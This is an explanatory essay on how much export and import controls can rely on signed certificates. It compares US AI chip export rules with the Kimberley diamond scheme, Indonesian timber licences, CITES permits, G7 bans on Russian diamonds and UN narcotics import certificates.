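# Reliance on exporters' certificates in trade controls for AI chips

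## What a trade certificate is asked to prove

A trade certificate is a signed document in which a government or a firm vouches for something about goods that officials across a border cannot easily check for themselves. Governments use these certificates to control trade in diamonds, timber, narcotic drugs and weapons. Since 2022 the United States has also come to depend on signed statements in its controls on AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules and grants the permits. Much of what BIS wants to know about a chip happens abroad after the sale, so it has to rely on other people's statements. Anyone who designs such a control has to decide whose statements to trust and on which matters.

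The word "certificate" covers very different documents. The Kimberley Process is an international scheme to stop rebel forces from financing wars with diamonds. When a member state exports a parcel of rough diamonds, its officials validate a certificate, which names the country of origin if the stones all come from one country. The scheme's founding text, an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), defines the country of origin as the place of mining or extraction. The buyer of a server full of AI chips bound for, say, a data centre in Malaysia instead signs a statement that the server will stay in that building and that no forbidden company will use it.

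An official who certifies the origin of diamonds may be mistaken or bribed, but later events can't change where the diamonds were mined. A buyer who signs a statement about a server is partly promising and partly predicting what will happen to it, so a statement made sincerely in March can be false by June.

A provenance certificate is a document, like those used for diamonds, in which an exporting state vouches for a fact already settled at export. (The Kimberley text uses "country of provenance" more narrowly, for the last member state that exported the shipment.) An end-use statement is a signed promise by a buyer, or by its government, about who will use goods and for what.

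### The parties to a sale

In a hypothetical example, a server maker in California sells a hundred servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which wants them in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

The server maker is the exporter, the firm that ships controlled goods abroad. The United States is the issuing state, whose officials grant the licence if the sale needs one. A licence is permission to export, whereas a certificate is an assertion that something is true. An exporter who applies for a licence usually has to attach assertions from itself and its customer, and BIS bases its decision partly on them.

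The Singapore company is the purchaser. A freight firm that takes charge of the crates along the way is an intermediate consignee. The data centre in Johor is the ultimate consignee because it receives the crates as a principal in the deal, not as an agent. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets these terms for licence applications, and one company may fill more than one role. The purchaser's address can be a very poor guide to where the chips go. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters in November 2026 that chips which Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had bought from Nvidia "did not even enter Singapore", according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating where Megaspeed's servers ended up.

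The same BIS list defines the end user as the person abroad who receives the goods and ultimately uses them. That definition fits a factory that buys a lathe, but it fits a data centre badly, because the company that rents the chips uses them without receiving them, while the operator receives them and uses them by renting them out. A glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) defines the end use as a description of how the ultimate consignee *intends* to use the goods, so an applicant who fills in that box truthfully has reported only an intention.

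If the Singapore company later ships the servers from Malaysia to China, that is a re-export, meaning a shipment of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another. If it hands them to a different firm in Johor, BIS calls that an in-country transfer. BIS claims authority over both. It also claims authority over a controlled chip after a foreign firm has built it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Diversion means moving the goods to a user, place or purpose that the licence or rule does not allow.

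Reliance in the invented sale also runs in the opposite direction from the diamond scheme. Under Kimberley, an importing state relies on assurances from an exporting state. With AI chips, the exporting state relies on a chain of assurances in which the Singapore company vouches to the Californian firm, which vouches to Washington. Most of the signatures come from private companies.

### Four tests

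Four questions decide how far anyone should trust a certificate, whatever the goods:

1. Could the signer observe the fact?
2. Does the signer lose by lying?
3. Does the paper belong to these particular goods and no others?
4. Does the fact stay true after import?

A certificate is good evidence of a fact only if the signer could observe that fact. An engineer in a laboratory can run a chip and measure its speed. A buyer can count the racks in its own building, but it cannot see who owns a customer that has hidden its owners. US chip controls require some statements about things no signer could have observed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter seeking a licence for certain chips to China to certify, among other things, that the recipient *will* screen its remote users rigorously, which is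 a prediction about another company's conduct. Such a certificate is still useful because it pushes the exporter to ask questions and gives prosecutors something to use in court if the exporter never asked. It makes the exporter responsible for the claim but is weak evidence that the claim is true.

A signer's incentive to lie depends on what they would lose and what the lie would earn. Kimberley members undertake not to trade rough diamonds with non-members, so a state outside the scheme cannot lawfully sell to them. A US exporter faces US courts, and it cannot accept a customer's assurance and ignore signs that it is false, because the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists, which officials may infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A newly created shell company abroad has much less to lose.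 The potential gains are large. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. A fine that would deter a machine-tool dealer may be too small to deter a scheme of that size.

The question about particular goods matters because a true statement about one crate is worthless if it is attached to another. Kimberley members have to ship stones in tamper-resistant containers, but a certificate describes a parcel and not each stone. If a parcel mixes stones from several countries, the origin field is filled with asterisks under the US rule that CustomsMobile reproduces. Chips should be easier to match to their certificates, since each can carry its own serial number, but the paperwork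 does not always include it. For some sales, the November 2026 rule requires monthly reports from sellers. The National Law Review's list of what goes into them covers the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product name and stock code, performance, quantity and date, but not serial numbers. Labels can also be removed. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a suspected smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, The Korea Times reports.

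Certified facts differ in how long they stay true. The country where a diamond was mined does not change, and a chip's designer and computing power are nearly as stable. But the chip's location, its owner and the customers who rent time on it can all change within hours. An end-use statement is at best evidence of the situation on the day it was signed, so somebody has to renew it by visiting, asking again or collecting some signal from the hardware. A control that relies on the statement without any such follow-up is trusting the buyer to keep its word.

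How much each test matters depends on the case. A weak penalty matters less if an inspector can easily check the fact, and a sealed, numbered crate does little good if the signer never knew what was in it. For the server in Malaysia, the main problems are that the signer cannot observe the future and that the fact does not last.

### From the designer to the cloud customer

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs an AI chip's circuit and determines what the chip will be able to do, but does not own the factory that makes it. It sends the design file to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that builds circuits on silicon wafers by photolithography, etching and deposition. BIS calls the foundry a front-end fabricator. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry for most leading AI chips. A packager then mounts the finished chip with its memory and tests it. Trade lawyers call packagers OSATs, for "outsourced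 semiconductor assembly and test".

Up to this point, the important facts are who supplied the design, what the chip can do, and how many were made. These are physical or contractual facts that someone present could have checked. A dishonest designer can still hide behind a front company, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) placed extra duties on foundries and packagers.

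Next a server maker installs the chips in machines, often eight to a server, or 72 in one of Nvidia's rack-sized systems. It may sell these directly or through a distributor, which may sell to a reseller. Once the machines reach a data centre, the operator very often rents them to a cloud customer, the last party in the chain, who may be in another country and may be renting on someone else's behalf.

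An exporter knows little about what happens to its products after delivery. A server maker has an order, a payment, a delivery address and a receipt. If it sold through a distributor, it may know only that the servers reached the distributor's warehouse. A chip designer that sells to server makers is even further removed from the final user. Smugglers take advantage of this by routing servers through third countries and intermediary companies. Reuters reports that Nvidia's supporters defend the company by saying it cannot track all its products once it has sold them.

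That defence is about half right. It describes what ordinary sales records can show, but a seller can also send inspectors, refuse customers who will not answer questions, or build reporting into the product. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. How much an exporter can find out depends partly on how much it is willing to spend.

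A chip seller learns about a data centre's tenants only what the operator chooses to share. Chinese technology companies lease roughly 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. BIS used to treat such leasing as outside its rules. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier advice that a firm providing computing capacity is not shipping any commodity, software or technology to the user. Since November 2026 BIS has expected sellers to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, so the exporter has to answer for companies with which it has no contract.

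### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power by total processing performance, or TPP. The basic step in running a neural network is the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP takes the chip's peak rate for that step, in trillions per second, doubles it (each step is a multiplication and an addition) and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

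TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The National Law Review (2026) gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200. At 8 bits, that corresponds to 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second, since 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. A chip that ran at half that rate on 16-bit numbers would have the same TPP, so a designer can't lower a chip's TPP by trading precision for speed.

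Nvidia's newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just under the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for chips it might license to China. TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Memory bandwidth is a large part of the difference between an H200 and an H100, and BIS set a separate ceiling on it.

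The November 2026 rule uses TPP for a different purpose. It adds up the TPP of all the chips to which a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, gives certain companies access, and sets a threshold of 12,000,000. By the National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, are enough to cross it. The hundred servers in the hypothetical Johor sale would total about 12.7 million if they held H100s.

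A chip's own TPP passes all four tests, since a laboratory can measure it on a sample before shipment and the result will be the same a year later. This running total, however, depends on who is renting what this month, across buildings that may have different owners. Only the operators have the contracts, not the seller, and every new lease changes the total.

### US controls since 2022

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in August 2022 and announced broad controls on advanced chips that October. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective 17 November 2023. The revision covered chips designed to fall just below the old thresholds and added countries in the Middle East. It also covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or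 in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever those companies operate.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*), and it never did.

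On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its presumption of denial for H200-class chips bound for China and Macau and moved to case-by-case licences, provided the exporter certifies a list of facts. On 19 November it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts renting computing power to restricted-country companies and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also tightens checks at chip factories and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Its text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where older rules use "AI". Before 19 November, a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no restricted-country parent could generally buy Nvidia's best servers without a licence, and any statement it signed about where they would stay normally went only to the seller.

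## Certifying where goods came from: diamonds, timber and wildlife

The Kimberley Process is the best-known arrangement in which states rely on one another's certificates of where goods came from. According to TRT World's *Kimberley process*, it grew out of civil wars in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia, where armed groups funded their fighting with diamonds, and its rules have applied since January 2003. The Kimberley Process reports that it has 60 participants representing 86 states, because the EU counts as one participant. The scheme covers only rough diamonds, meaning stones that have not been worked beyond simple sawing or splitting.

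How much an importing country learns from a Kimberley certificate depends on what the people involved in issuing it could observe, which varies a good deal between the mine and the airport.

### One parcel, from a river bed to Antwerp

A man digging river gravel in eastern Sierra Leone might find a few diamonds. A month later, they could be part of a 500-carat parcel on its way to Belgium. The parcel would weigh 100 grams and fit in an espresso cup.

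Checks at the pit depend almost entirely on Sierra Leone. The scheme's core document, which UK law reproduces as *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), requires each participant to set up "internal controls" that keep rebel stones out of its exports, but only makes recommendations on how. It recommends that governments license every small-scale digger and record each one's name, address, nationality or residence status, and permitted mining area. It also recommends that they license buyers and exporters and make them keep daily records of their dealings for five years. An inspector can therefore check licences and ledgers, but no official sees the stone come out of the ground. If a dealer buys a stone from a rebel-held pit across the border and enters it under a licensed digger's name, the ledger looks the same as if that digger had found it.

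The exporter then takes the parcel to a government office in Freetown. Officials there can weigh the stones and estimate their value, but they can't easily tell where a stone came from, because diamond is nearly pure carbon wherever it forms. An experienced valuer may recognise the usual mix of shapes and colours from a particular mine, but this works much better on a large unsorted parcel than on a handful of stones picked out by a dealer. The office therefore relies on licensing records and the exporter's own declaration that the stones are not conflict diamonds to establish origin. The core document only encourages offices to ask for that declaration.

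If satisfied, the office validates a certificate. It carries a unique number, the dates of issue and expiry, the names of the exporter and importer, the weight, the value in dollars, the number of parcels and, if all the stones come from the same country, the country of origin. It also states, in fixed wording, that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. This is a claim about procedure, so where the procedure is weak, an official can sign it in good faith for a diamond that a rebel sold.

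Officials seal the stones and the certificate in a tamper-resistant container, and should email the details to the importing office. The scheme is much stronger from this point on, because officials at both ends can see what they are vouching for. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, the parcel may enter only if its seals are unbroken and a validated certificate clearly identifies it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the diamond offices specimens of every participant's certificates, stamps and signatures. Antwerp's officers can open every container or choose which ones to open based on risk. An officer who opens this one can tell whether it holds 500 carats of rough diamonds worth roughly the stated sum, and would probably notice a swap or missing stones, but would have very little chance of noticing that some of the stones came from the wrong side of a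 border.

Forged certificates seem to be a smaller problem than genuine certificates issued for the wrong stones. Mark Van Bockstael, who chaired the scheme's group of diamond experts, writes in *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare, Industry Caution Is Still Recommended* that alerts about forgeries go out several times a year, and the Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake papers from the Democratic Republic of Congo. An officer can compare a certificate with genuine specimens or ask the supposed issuer, but neither check reveals that a corrupt or careless official put a genuine certificate on the wrong stones.

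The EU office must confirm the certificate within ten working days of its submission. Participants also agree to send the exporting office a receipt with the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight and the names of both firms. The receipt lets Freetown check that the shipment was real and that nobody altered the weight or reused the certificate number. If the papers or seals are wrong, the EU office detains the parcel and has a month to inform the country that supposedly issued the certificate. The office may release the stones once an honest mistake has been corrected.

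The stones' origin becomes even harder to trace once the parcel is opened. A dealer in Antwerp sorts the Sierra Leonean stones by size and quality, mixes them with stones from Angola and Canada, and sells the new parcel to Dubai. The EU office must issue a new certificate for that shipment, and the exporter must first supply conclusive evidence that the stones entered lawfully. If the exporter belongs to a recognised trade association, the office may accept the exporter's signed declaration as that evidence. Members of these associations guarantee on every invoice that their stones are not conflict diamonds, relying on personal knowledge or on a written guarantee from their own supplier, and an independent auditor checks that they keep the records. The government certificate can therefore depend on a series of private guarantees, and it usually no longer lists the country of origin because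 the parcel is mixed.

Officials from member states also visit one another's countries to review their controls, and the World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, an account from the industry's own lobby, describes follow-up visits where reviewers suspect a breach. The reports circulate among members, but the precise recommendations almost never become public. Under the core document, a review mission needs the consent of the country under review, and members reach decisions by consensus, so an accused country can block the response. An early review by the Kimberley Process found that the technical provisions worked well on the whole, citing seizures and prosecutions, but identified internal controls as the major problem. As the parcel's journey suggests, the scheme protects a parcel fairly well between one seal and the next, but is much worse at establishing what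 belonged in it when it was first sealed.

### What the trade figures can catch

Because every certified export should turn up as an import somewhere, members can look for fraud by matching records, that is, by comparing what one country says it shipped with what another says it received. They publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every half-year. The Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026) gives these totals for 2025:

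| | Exports | Imports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 30,583 | 30,469 | 0.4% |
| Million carats | 264.1 | 263.6 | 0.2% |
| Billion dollars | 25.28 | 25.60 | 1.3% |

These gaps are small and could have innocent causes, such as parcels in transit at the end of the year or valuers disagreeing about a price. But world totals are a poor test, because an excess in one country can cancel a shortfall in another. A serious investigator would compare the records of pairs of countries, such as Angola's reported shipments to the Emirates and the Emirates' reported receipts from Angola, and then check individual certificates.

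Export and import records can match perfectly even when a diamond's declared origin is false. If smugglers carry a stone over a border and a dealer declares it there as locally mined, it leaves on a genuine certificate, and both countries' records contain the same false origin because they rely on that certificate. Detecting this kind of fraud requires comparing a country's exports with what its mines could plausibly produce. After such a comparison, members removed the Republic of Congo from the scheme in 2004 because it could not account for exporting far more diamonds than it appeared to mine. They readmitted it in 2007.

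Re-export makes the comparison harder. Members exported 264 million carats in 2025 but mined only 99 million, so the average carat crossed a border more than two and a half times (ignoring stocks). Dubai is the main re-export hub. The United Arab Emirates has no diamond mines, yet in 2025 it issued 14,537 certificates, almost half the world total, and received 4,825. Each time a dealer there opens a parcel and makes up a new one, another certificate replaces the papers from the country where the stones were mined.

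The prices are odd too. In 2024 the Emirates imported rough diamonds at an average of $87.67 a carat and exported them at $114.75, according to the Kimberley Process' *United Arab Emirates* page. The 2025 totals work out to about $78 and $104. Part of the rise is surely legitimate, since dealers get more for well-sorted stones and their mix of goods may change from year to year. But the same pattern would appear if exporters in mining countries declared too low a value, moving the profit to Dubai, where their home tax office couldn't reach it. The certificate can't show whether this is happening because it would carry the same low value. An analyst would need independent valuations at the first export, and those are only as reliable as the valuers in that office.

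### Whose violence counts

It is hard to say how much the Kimberley Process has reduced the trade in conflict diamonds. The usual estimate is that they made up about 4 percent of world diamond production by value in the late 1990s. In *Revealing the dark side of the moon*, the World Diamond Council concedes that many people disputed this figure, at a time when nobody had reliable production statistics and the Soviet Union had treated its own as a state secret. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had also ended in 2002, before the scheme began, so a simple before-and-after comparison wrongly credits the scheme with the effects of peace. The scheme probably did help to keep later rebels out of the legal trade, but a precise percentage for the reduction would not be very reliable.

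The Central African Republic was the kind of case the Kimberley Process was meant for. After a violent coup in 2013, amid widespread reports that rebels were financing themselves through diamonds, the scheme banned the country's rough diamond exports. Members partly eased the ban between 2015 and 2019, but progress then stalled amid geopolitical tensions after mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group arrived, according to *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS. Members have since lifted the ban, which was the scheme's last remaining embargo.

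The partial easing allowed exports from districts that the government controlled. Officials therefore had to certify the district a stone came from, not just the country, although nothing about a stone reveals its district and diggers and dealers can walk from one district to the next. Smugglers also took stones out through neighbouring countries during the ban. Such an embargo stops honest exporters who use official channels, but whether it stops rebels depends on how well neighbouring countries control their own diggers.

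The scheme's core document limits conflict diamonds to those that "rebel movements or their allies" use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields in the east of the country and killed many of the small-scale miners there. Because the soldiers belonged to the recognised government, the stones were not conflict diamonds under this definition. Members did restrict Marange exports in 2009, on the ground that Zimbabwe was not meeting the scheme's standards, but allowed them again in 2011. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to create the scheme, left it that December. An importing officer could rely on a 2012 certificate for Marange stones as evidence that they had not financed a rebellion, but not as evidence that they were free of violence by the army.

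Attempts to widen the definition have been blocked by the consensus rule. At the 2023 plenary, the members' annual meeting, Ukraine and its supporters wanted to examine whether Russia's diamonds were paying for its invasion. Russia refused any communiqué that acknowledged the request, and the meeting ended without one for the first time, TRT World reports. Two years later the World Diamond Council, African producers and civil society groups backed a definition that would have covered violence by states and private actors (Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025)). The plenary that ended in New Delhi on 4 December 2026 adopted four decisions, on funding, the budget and the succession of chairs, none of which concerned the definition (Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions*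 (2026)).

### Audited timber and wildlife permits

In Indonesia's timber trade with the EU, by contrast, officials rely on audits of the companies that cut, move and process the wood, rather than trying to establish the facts afresh for each shipment.

The arrangement is part of a wider EU programme called Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT). The EU and Indonesia signed an agreement in 2013, and Indonesia began issuing licences in 2016, according to Chatham House's *Country Note Indonesia*. Despite its name, a FLEGT licence is a provenance certificate, and EU customs will not admit Indonesian products covered by the agreement without one.

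The licence relies on an Indonesian system called SVLK, which is compulsory for exporters of forest products. Auditors check whether a forest company has the right to cut and whether a sawmill or furniture maker can trace its wood back to a legal source. A company that passes can obtain a document for each consignment from a government-authorised body. According to Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that works on timber certification, the document covers both Indonesia's legality standard and its supply-chain control requirements. A year after licensing began, the system had certified 23 million hectares of forest and 3,498 enterprises, Timberbiz reported, and a joint meeting of experts judged that licensing had gone smoothly overall, with some shortcomings.

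A timber auditor can inspect much more of the supply chain than the Freetown diamond office can, including the forest and the mill's books. The agreement also provides for independent audits of the whole system, as the European Commission told the Council when it proposed the deal. The system is weakest between audits, when a mill with a valid certificate can mix in a few truckloads of illegal logs and adjust its yield figures to hide them. Once the logs are sawn, a customs officer in Rotterdam can check the quantity of plywood but has no practical way to tell legal wood from illegal.

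An exporting country can also change what its certificate attests. A FLEGT licence certifies that wood is legal under Indonesian law, and Indonesia can change that law. Indonesian campaigners made a version of this point in Auriga Nusantara's *SVLK Under Siege*, when they objected to moves to weaken the checks. They argued that buyers would lose confidence and that Indonesia would be pushed into low-value markets. Their argument suggests that export earnings help sustain support for the system within Indonesia.

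Wildlife export permits combine a fact about the past with a judgment about the future. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) sorts species into three appendices, with the most endangered in Appendix I. Before wild python skins, for example, can leave a country, a government office called the Management Authority must be satisfied that they were obtained without breaking that country's conservation laws. CITES's *Guidance for Making Legal Acquisition Findings* (2019) traces this duty to the treaty itself. For species in Appendices I and II, scientists who advise the government must also find that the export will not harm the species' survival.

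Both findings rely more on documents and general knowledge than on the specimen itself. Under the rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, officials assessing a plant or animal collected in the wild in the United States consider the site, whether the species occurs there, how abundant it is and, where necessary, whether the collector had permission from the landowner or agency. These questions work well against clumsy lies, such as a claim to have collected an orchid where it doesn't grow, but less well against a poacher who can name a plausible forest. *Concept of legality in CITES and Legal Acquisition Findings* (2018), by the Center for Biological Diversity, CIEL and Defenders of Wildlife, notes that the member states do at least recommend that a Management Authority refuse to let specimens go without evidence of legal origin, even when a court has ordered it to issue the permit.

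For Appendix I species, the importing country must issue a permit as well. Its scientists must find that the purpose of the import will not harm the species, and other officials must be satisfied that the trade is not primarily commercial. The importing state therefore judges for itself the part of the trade that takes place on its own territory, rather than relying on a foreign certificate. Controls on narcotic drugs also use import authorisations, though more to control quantities than purposes.

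CITES reports that most of the member governments responding to a survey had encountered imports or re-exports whose legality was in doubt, in some cases because of irregularities in the export permit. The survey counted governments, not shipments, so it cannot show how often permits fail. It does suggest that many officials do not treat a properly stamped permit as sufficient proof that a shipment is legal.

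### Keeping out Russian diamonds

In December 2023, G7 leaders agreed to ban Russian diamonds, but the existing worldwide certification scheme for diamonds was of little use for this.

One reason is again the definition, which covers rebel movements but not Russia's government, so a parcel from a Russian mine can have a valid Kimberley certificate. That certificate would name Russia. But if a dealer in Dubai mixes Russian stones with African ones, the new certificate need not name any mining country, and if a workshop in India polishes them, the polished stones have no Kimberley certificate. The G7 wanted to catch stones that had gone through third countries, and Kimberley certificates can't trace them through either step.

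In its first guidance on the ban, the European Commission (2023) described a shared blockchain ledger that would check each diamond against traceability systems and record a "G7 certificate" if the diamond passed. The Commission planned to pilot the ledger from March 2024 and make it compulsory from that September.

A simpler version of this exists for rough stones. According to the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025), rough diamonds of half a carat or more must go to the government's Diamond Office in Antwerp for verification, including a physical check, unless they already have a G7 certificate. Belgium already handles 99.99 percent of the EU's rough imports. The office issues a 35-digit number that the importer enters on the customs declaration, and a registry stores the certificates. Since March 2025, importers have had to provide invoices and the transport route,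 and a Kimberley certificate for a mixed parcel has had to list every country where its stones were mined. The EU has in effect made foreign offices provide information that the Kimberley minimum standard lets them omit.

This improves the paperwork, but the Antwerp officer who accepts a list reading "Angola, Botswana, Sierra Leone" is still relying on what somebody abroad knew when they wrote it. Physical inspection can confirm the weight and may raise suspicion about a stone that looks out of place. In November 2024, Botswana and the G7's technical team announced plans for a second certification point, in Botswana (European Commission's *Botswana to establish export certification point for rough diamonds with G7 collaboration* (2024)). An office in a mining country has the advantage that it can examine stones before anyone has mixed them.

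The EU twice delayed compulsory traceability for polished diamonds, then dropped it. Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* reported that the EU postponed the system to March 2025 and then, for polished stones, to January 2026. The Council attributed the second delay to unsolved "governance issues" that needed work with the G7 and other countries. In December 2025 the Commission said that ordinary documents would remain acceptable because countries could not agree on what evidence to require. The EU's twentieth sanctions package, in 2026, then replaced the traceability requirement for polished stones with a due-diligence statement, in which the importer must confirm that the diamonds were not mined, processed or produced in Russia, according to the law firm Fidal's *Adoption of the 20th Sanctions Package against Russia*. The scheme began with a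 ledger for checking each stone's history, but for polished stones, which are what most people buy, it now relies on a statement signed by the company that wants to sell them. National authorities can ask to see supporting evidence, such as invoices, a laboratory's grading report or an extract from a commercial tracing platform.

Even a perfect laboratory test of origin would not settle every case. The EU exempts Russian stones that were already outside Russia when the relevant stage of the ban took effect, and the United States has a similar waiver, which it extended in August 2026 to September 2027 (IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*). Whether these stones can be imported legally depends on where they were on a particular day in 2024, which no chemical analysis can show. The proof has to be a stock record from the time, and such a record could be backdated.

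Russian officials say the whole effort is unworkable. Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026) reports that Alexei Moiseev, a deputy finance minister, told reporters he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond, and predicted that polished stones would cost more in G7 markets. He has an obvious interest in saying so. The half-carat threshold partly answers his objection by exempting the smallest stones, but two years of postponement suggest that he has a point about the cost.

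### Four tests, and the threat of losing buyers

Set against the four tests from the previous section, the documents come out like this:

| Document | Could the signer observe the fact? | Does the signer lose by lying? | Is it tied to these goods? | Does the fact last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley certificate | Weight and seal, yes; the mine, often not | The state can lose every legal buyer | Yes, until someone opens the parcel | Yes, though mixing destroys the record of it |
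| Indonesian timber licence | Auditors see forests and mills at intervals | The company can lose its certificate, the country its EU sales | To a consignment, not to a log | Yes |
| CITES export permit | Partly, through records and field knowledge | Other members can suspend trade | To a species and a quantity, sometimes a tag | Legal origin, yes; sustainability needs a fresh look |
| EU statement for polished diamonds | Rarely; importers rely on suppliers | The importer risks EU penalties | Best where a laboratory has graded the stone | Yes, but exempt stones need old stock records |

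This kind of certificate can work at all because an importing country does not have to keep watching a diamond after it has arrived (last column).

The column on observation is much less comfortable. It depends less on the scheme than on how people produce the goods. Botswana's diamonds come mainly from a few large industrial pits, where the state can station people and knows roughly what each pit yields. A false certificate there would need the mine's own records to be wrong. Sierra Leone's come in good part from diggers scattered along rivers. Both countries issue the same form with the same legal weight, and an importer who treats the two as equal is ignoring most of what matters about them. (A chip factory is far closer to the pit than to the river.)

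If observation is often this weak, the schemes must work in good part because exclusion hurts trade. There is decent evidence for this. Governments with little interest in conflict diamonds have set up licensing systems, sealed containers and statistical offices because they cannot legally sell to other members without them. All of them met their reporting duties for 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Indonesian campaigners defend timber checks by pointing to lost sales. The Republic of Congo lost its legal market in 2004 and won readmission in 2007.

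But a threat to a country's exports puts pressure on its government, which is rarely the one smuggling. The threat gives ministers a reason to run an export office and publish figures that add up, but a much weaker reason to find out whether the figures are true, since consistent false figures keep the market open just as well. It worked on the Republic of Congo because outsiders could calculate from published figures that they were impossible. Where nobody can detect a false certificate, the penalty for issuing one is theoretical. So certificates seem to exist because countries want market access, and how far a particular one deserves belief seems to depend on independent evidence, such as a seal, an audit or a production figure that someone else can test.

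The threat of exclusion also works only if enough buyers join in. Kimberley members make up nearly the whole market, so exclusion is a serious threat to a small producer. But Kimberley decides by consensus, so Russia, which mined 32 percent of the world's carats in 2025, would have to agree to its own exclusion. The G7 could act alone, but most rough diamonds go elsewhere. India and the Emirates took about 75 percent of the carats imported worldwide that year. Russian miners cut production by 15.5 percent in 2025, which Kommersant attributes to an effort to stabilise prices, yet the country's exports fell by only 2 percent in carats. Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* (2026) reports that Russia also kept its lead in production by value. The G7 may have lowered the price Russia gets for its stones, but Russia has so far kept its market.

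## Certifying what will happen after import: drugs, weapons and Cold War technology

Under the Kimberley scheme, the importing state promises nothing about what happens to the diamonds after import, because there is little concern about how legal diamonds are used. With morphine, missiles or precision machine tools, the exporting state worries mainly about what happens after delivery, in a country where its own police have no powers. Several treaties and alliances have tried to solve this by also requiring a signed promise from the importing side, usually from its government. That government can license the buyer, inspect the warehouse and prosecute thieves, so its promise should be more reliable than a private firm's.

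### Twenty kilograms of morphine

The longest-running scheme of this kind covers narcotic drugs, and its current rules are in Article 31 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*. Suppose a wholesaler in Lusaka, Zambia, wants to buy twenty kilograms of morphine from a factory in Scotland.

The wholesaler first applies to Zambia's drug regulator, which checks that the firm is licensed to trade in narcotics and that the order fits within the country's estimate. An estimate is a government's forecast of how much of each drug its country will need that year for medicine and science. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, must confirm each estimate before it takes effect. If Zambia had an estimate of 50 kilograms and had already imported 35, British officials would have to refuse a 20-kilogram export, because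 the treaty forbids governments to knowingly permit exports that would take a country's imports above its estimate.

If the order fits, the regulator issues an import certificate, which records the Zambian government's approval of this particular purchase. The wholesaler sends it to the Scottish factory, which must present it to the British authorities when applying for an export authorisation. That authorisation gives the name and quantity of the drug, the names and addresses of both firms, the period allowed for shipment, and the number and date of the Zambian certificate. One copy travels with the morphine, and the British government sends another directly to Zambia.

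Officials in any country where the shipment stops on the way must see a copy of the authorisation and take steps to prevent the drugs from going anywhere else. If someone asks to reroute the consignment, the transit country must treat the request as a new export that needs new permissions. Customs officers must detain a consignment that arrives without an authorisation.

When the morphine reaches Lusaka, or when the period allowed for the import ends, the Zambian government returns the export authorisation to Britain with a note of the quantity that arrived. If that quantity differs from the amount authorised, or the document never comes back, British officials know to ask why. They don't have to rely on the factory or the wholesaler, which both have an interest in the sale.

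The League of Nations' *Studies and Documents Regarding the Working of the System of Import Certificates* (1935) traces the scheme to controls that Britain used during the First World War, which the League recommended to all governments from 1921. An exporting government could insist on seeing an import certificate, but it had no regular way to learn whether the drugs had arrived until a 1925 treaty added the returned paper.

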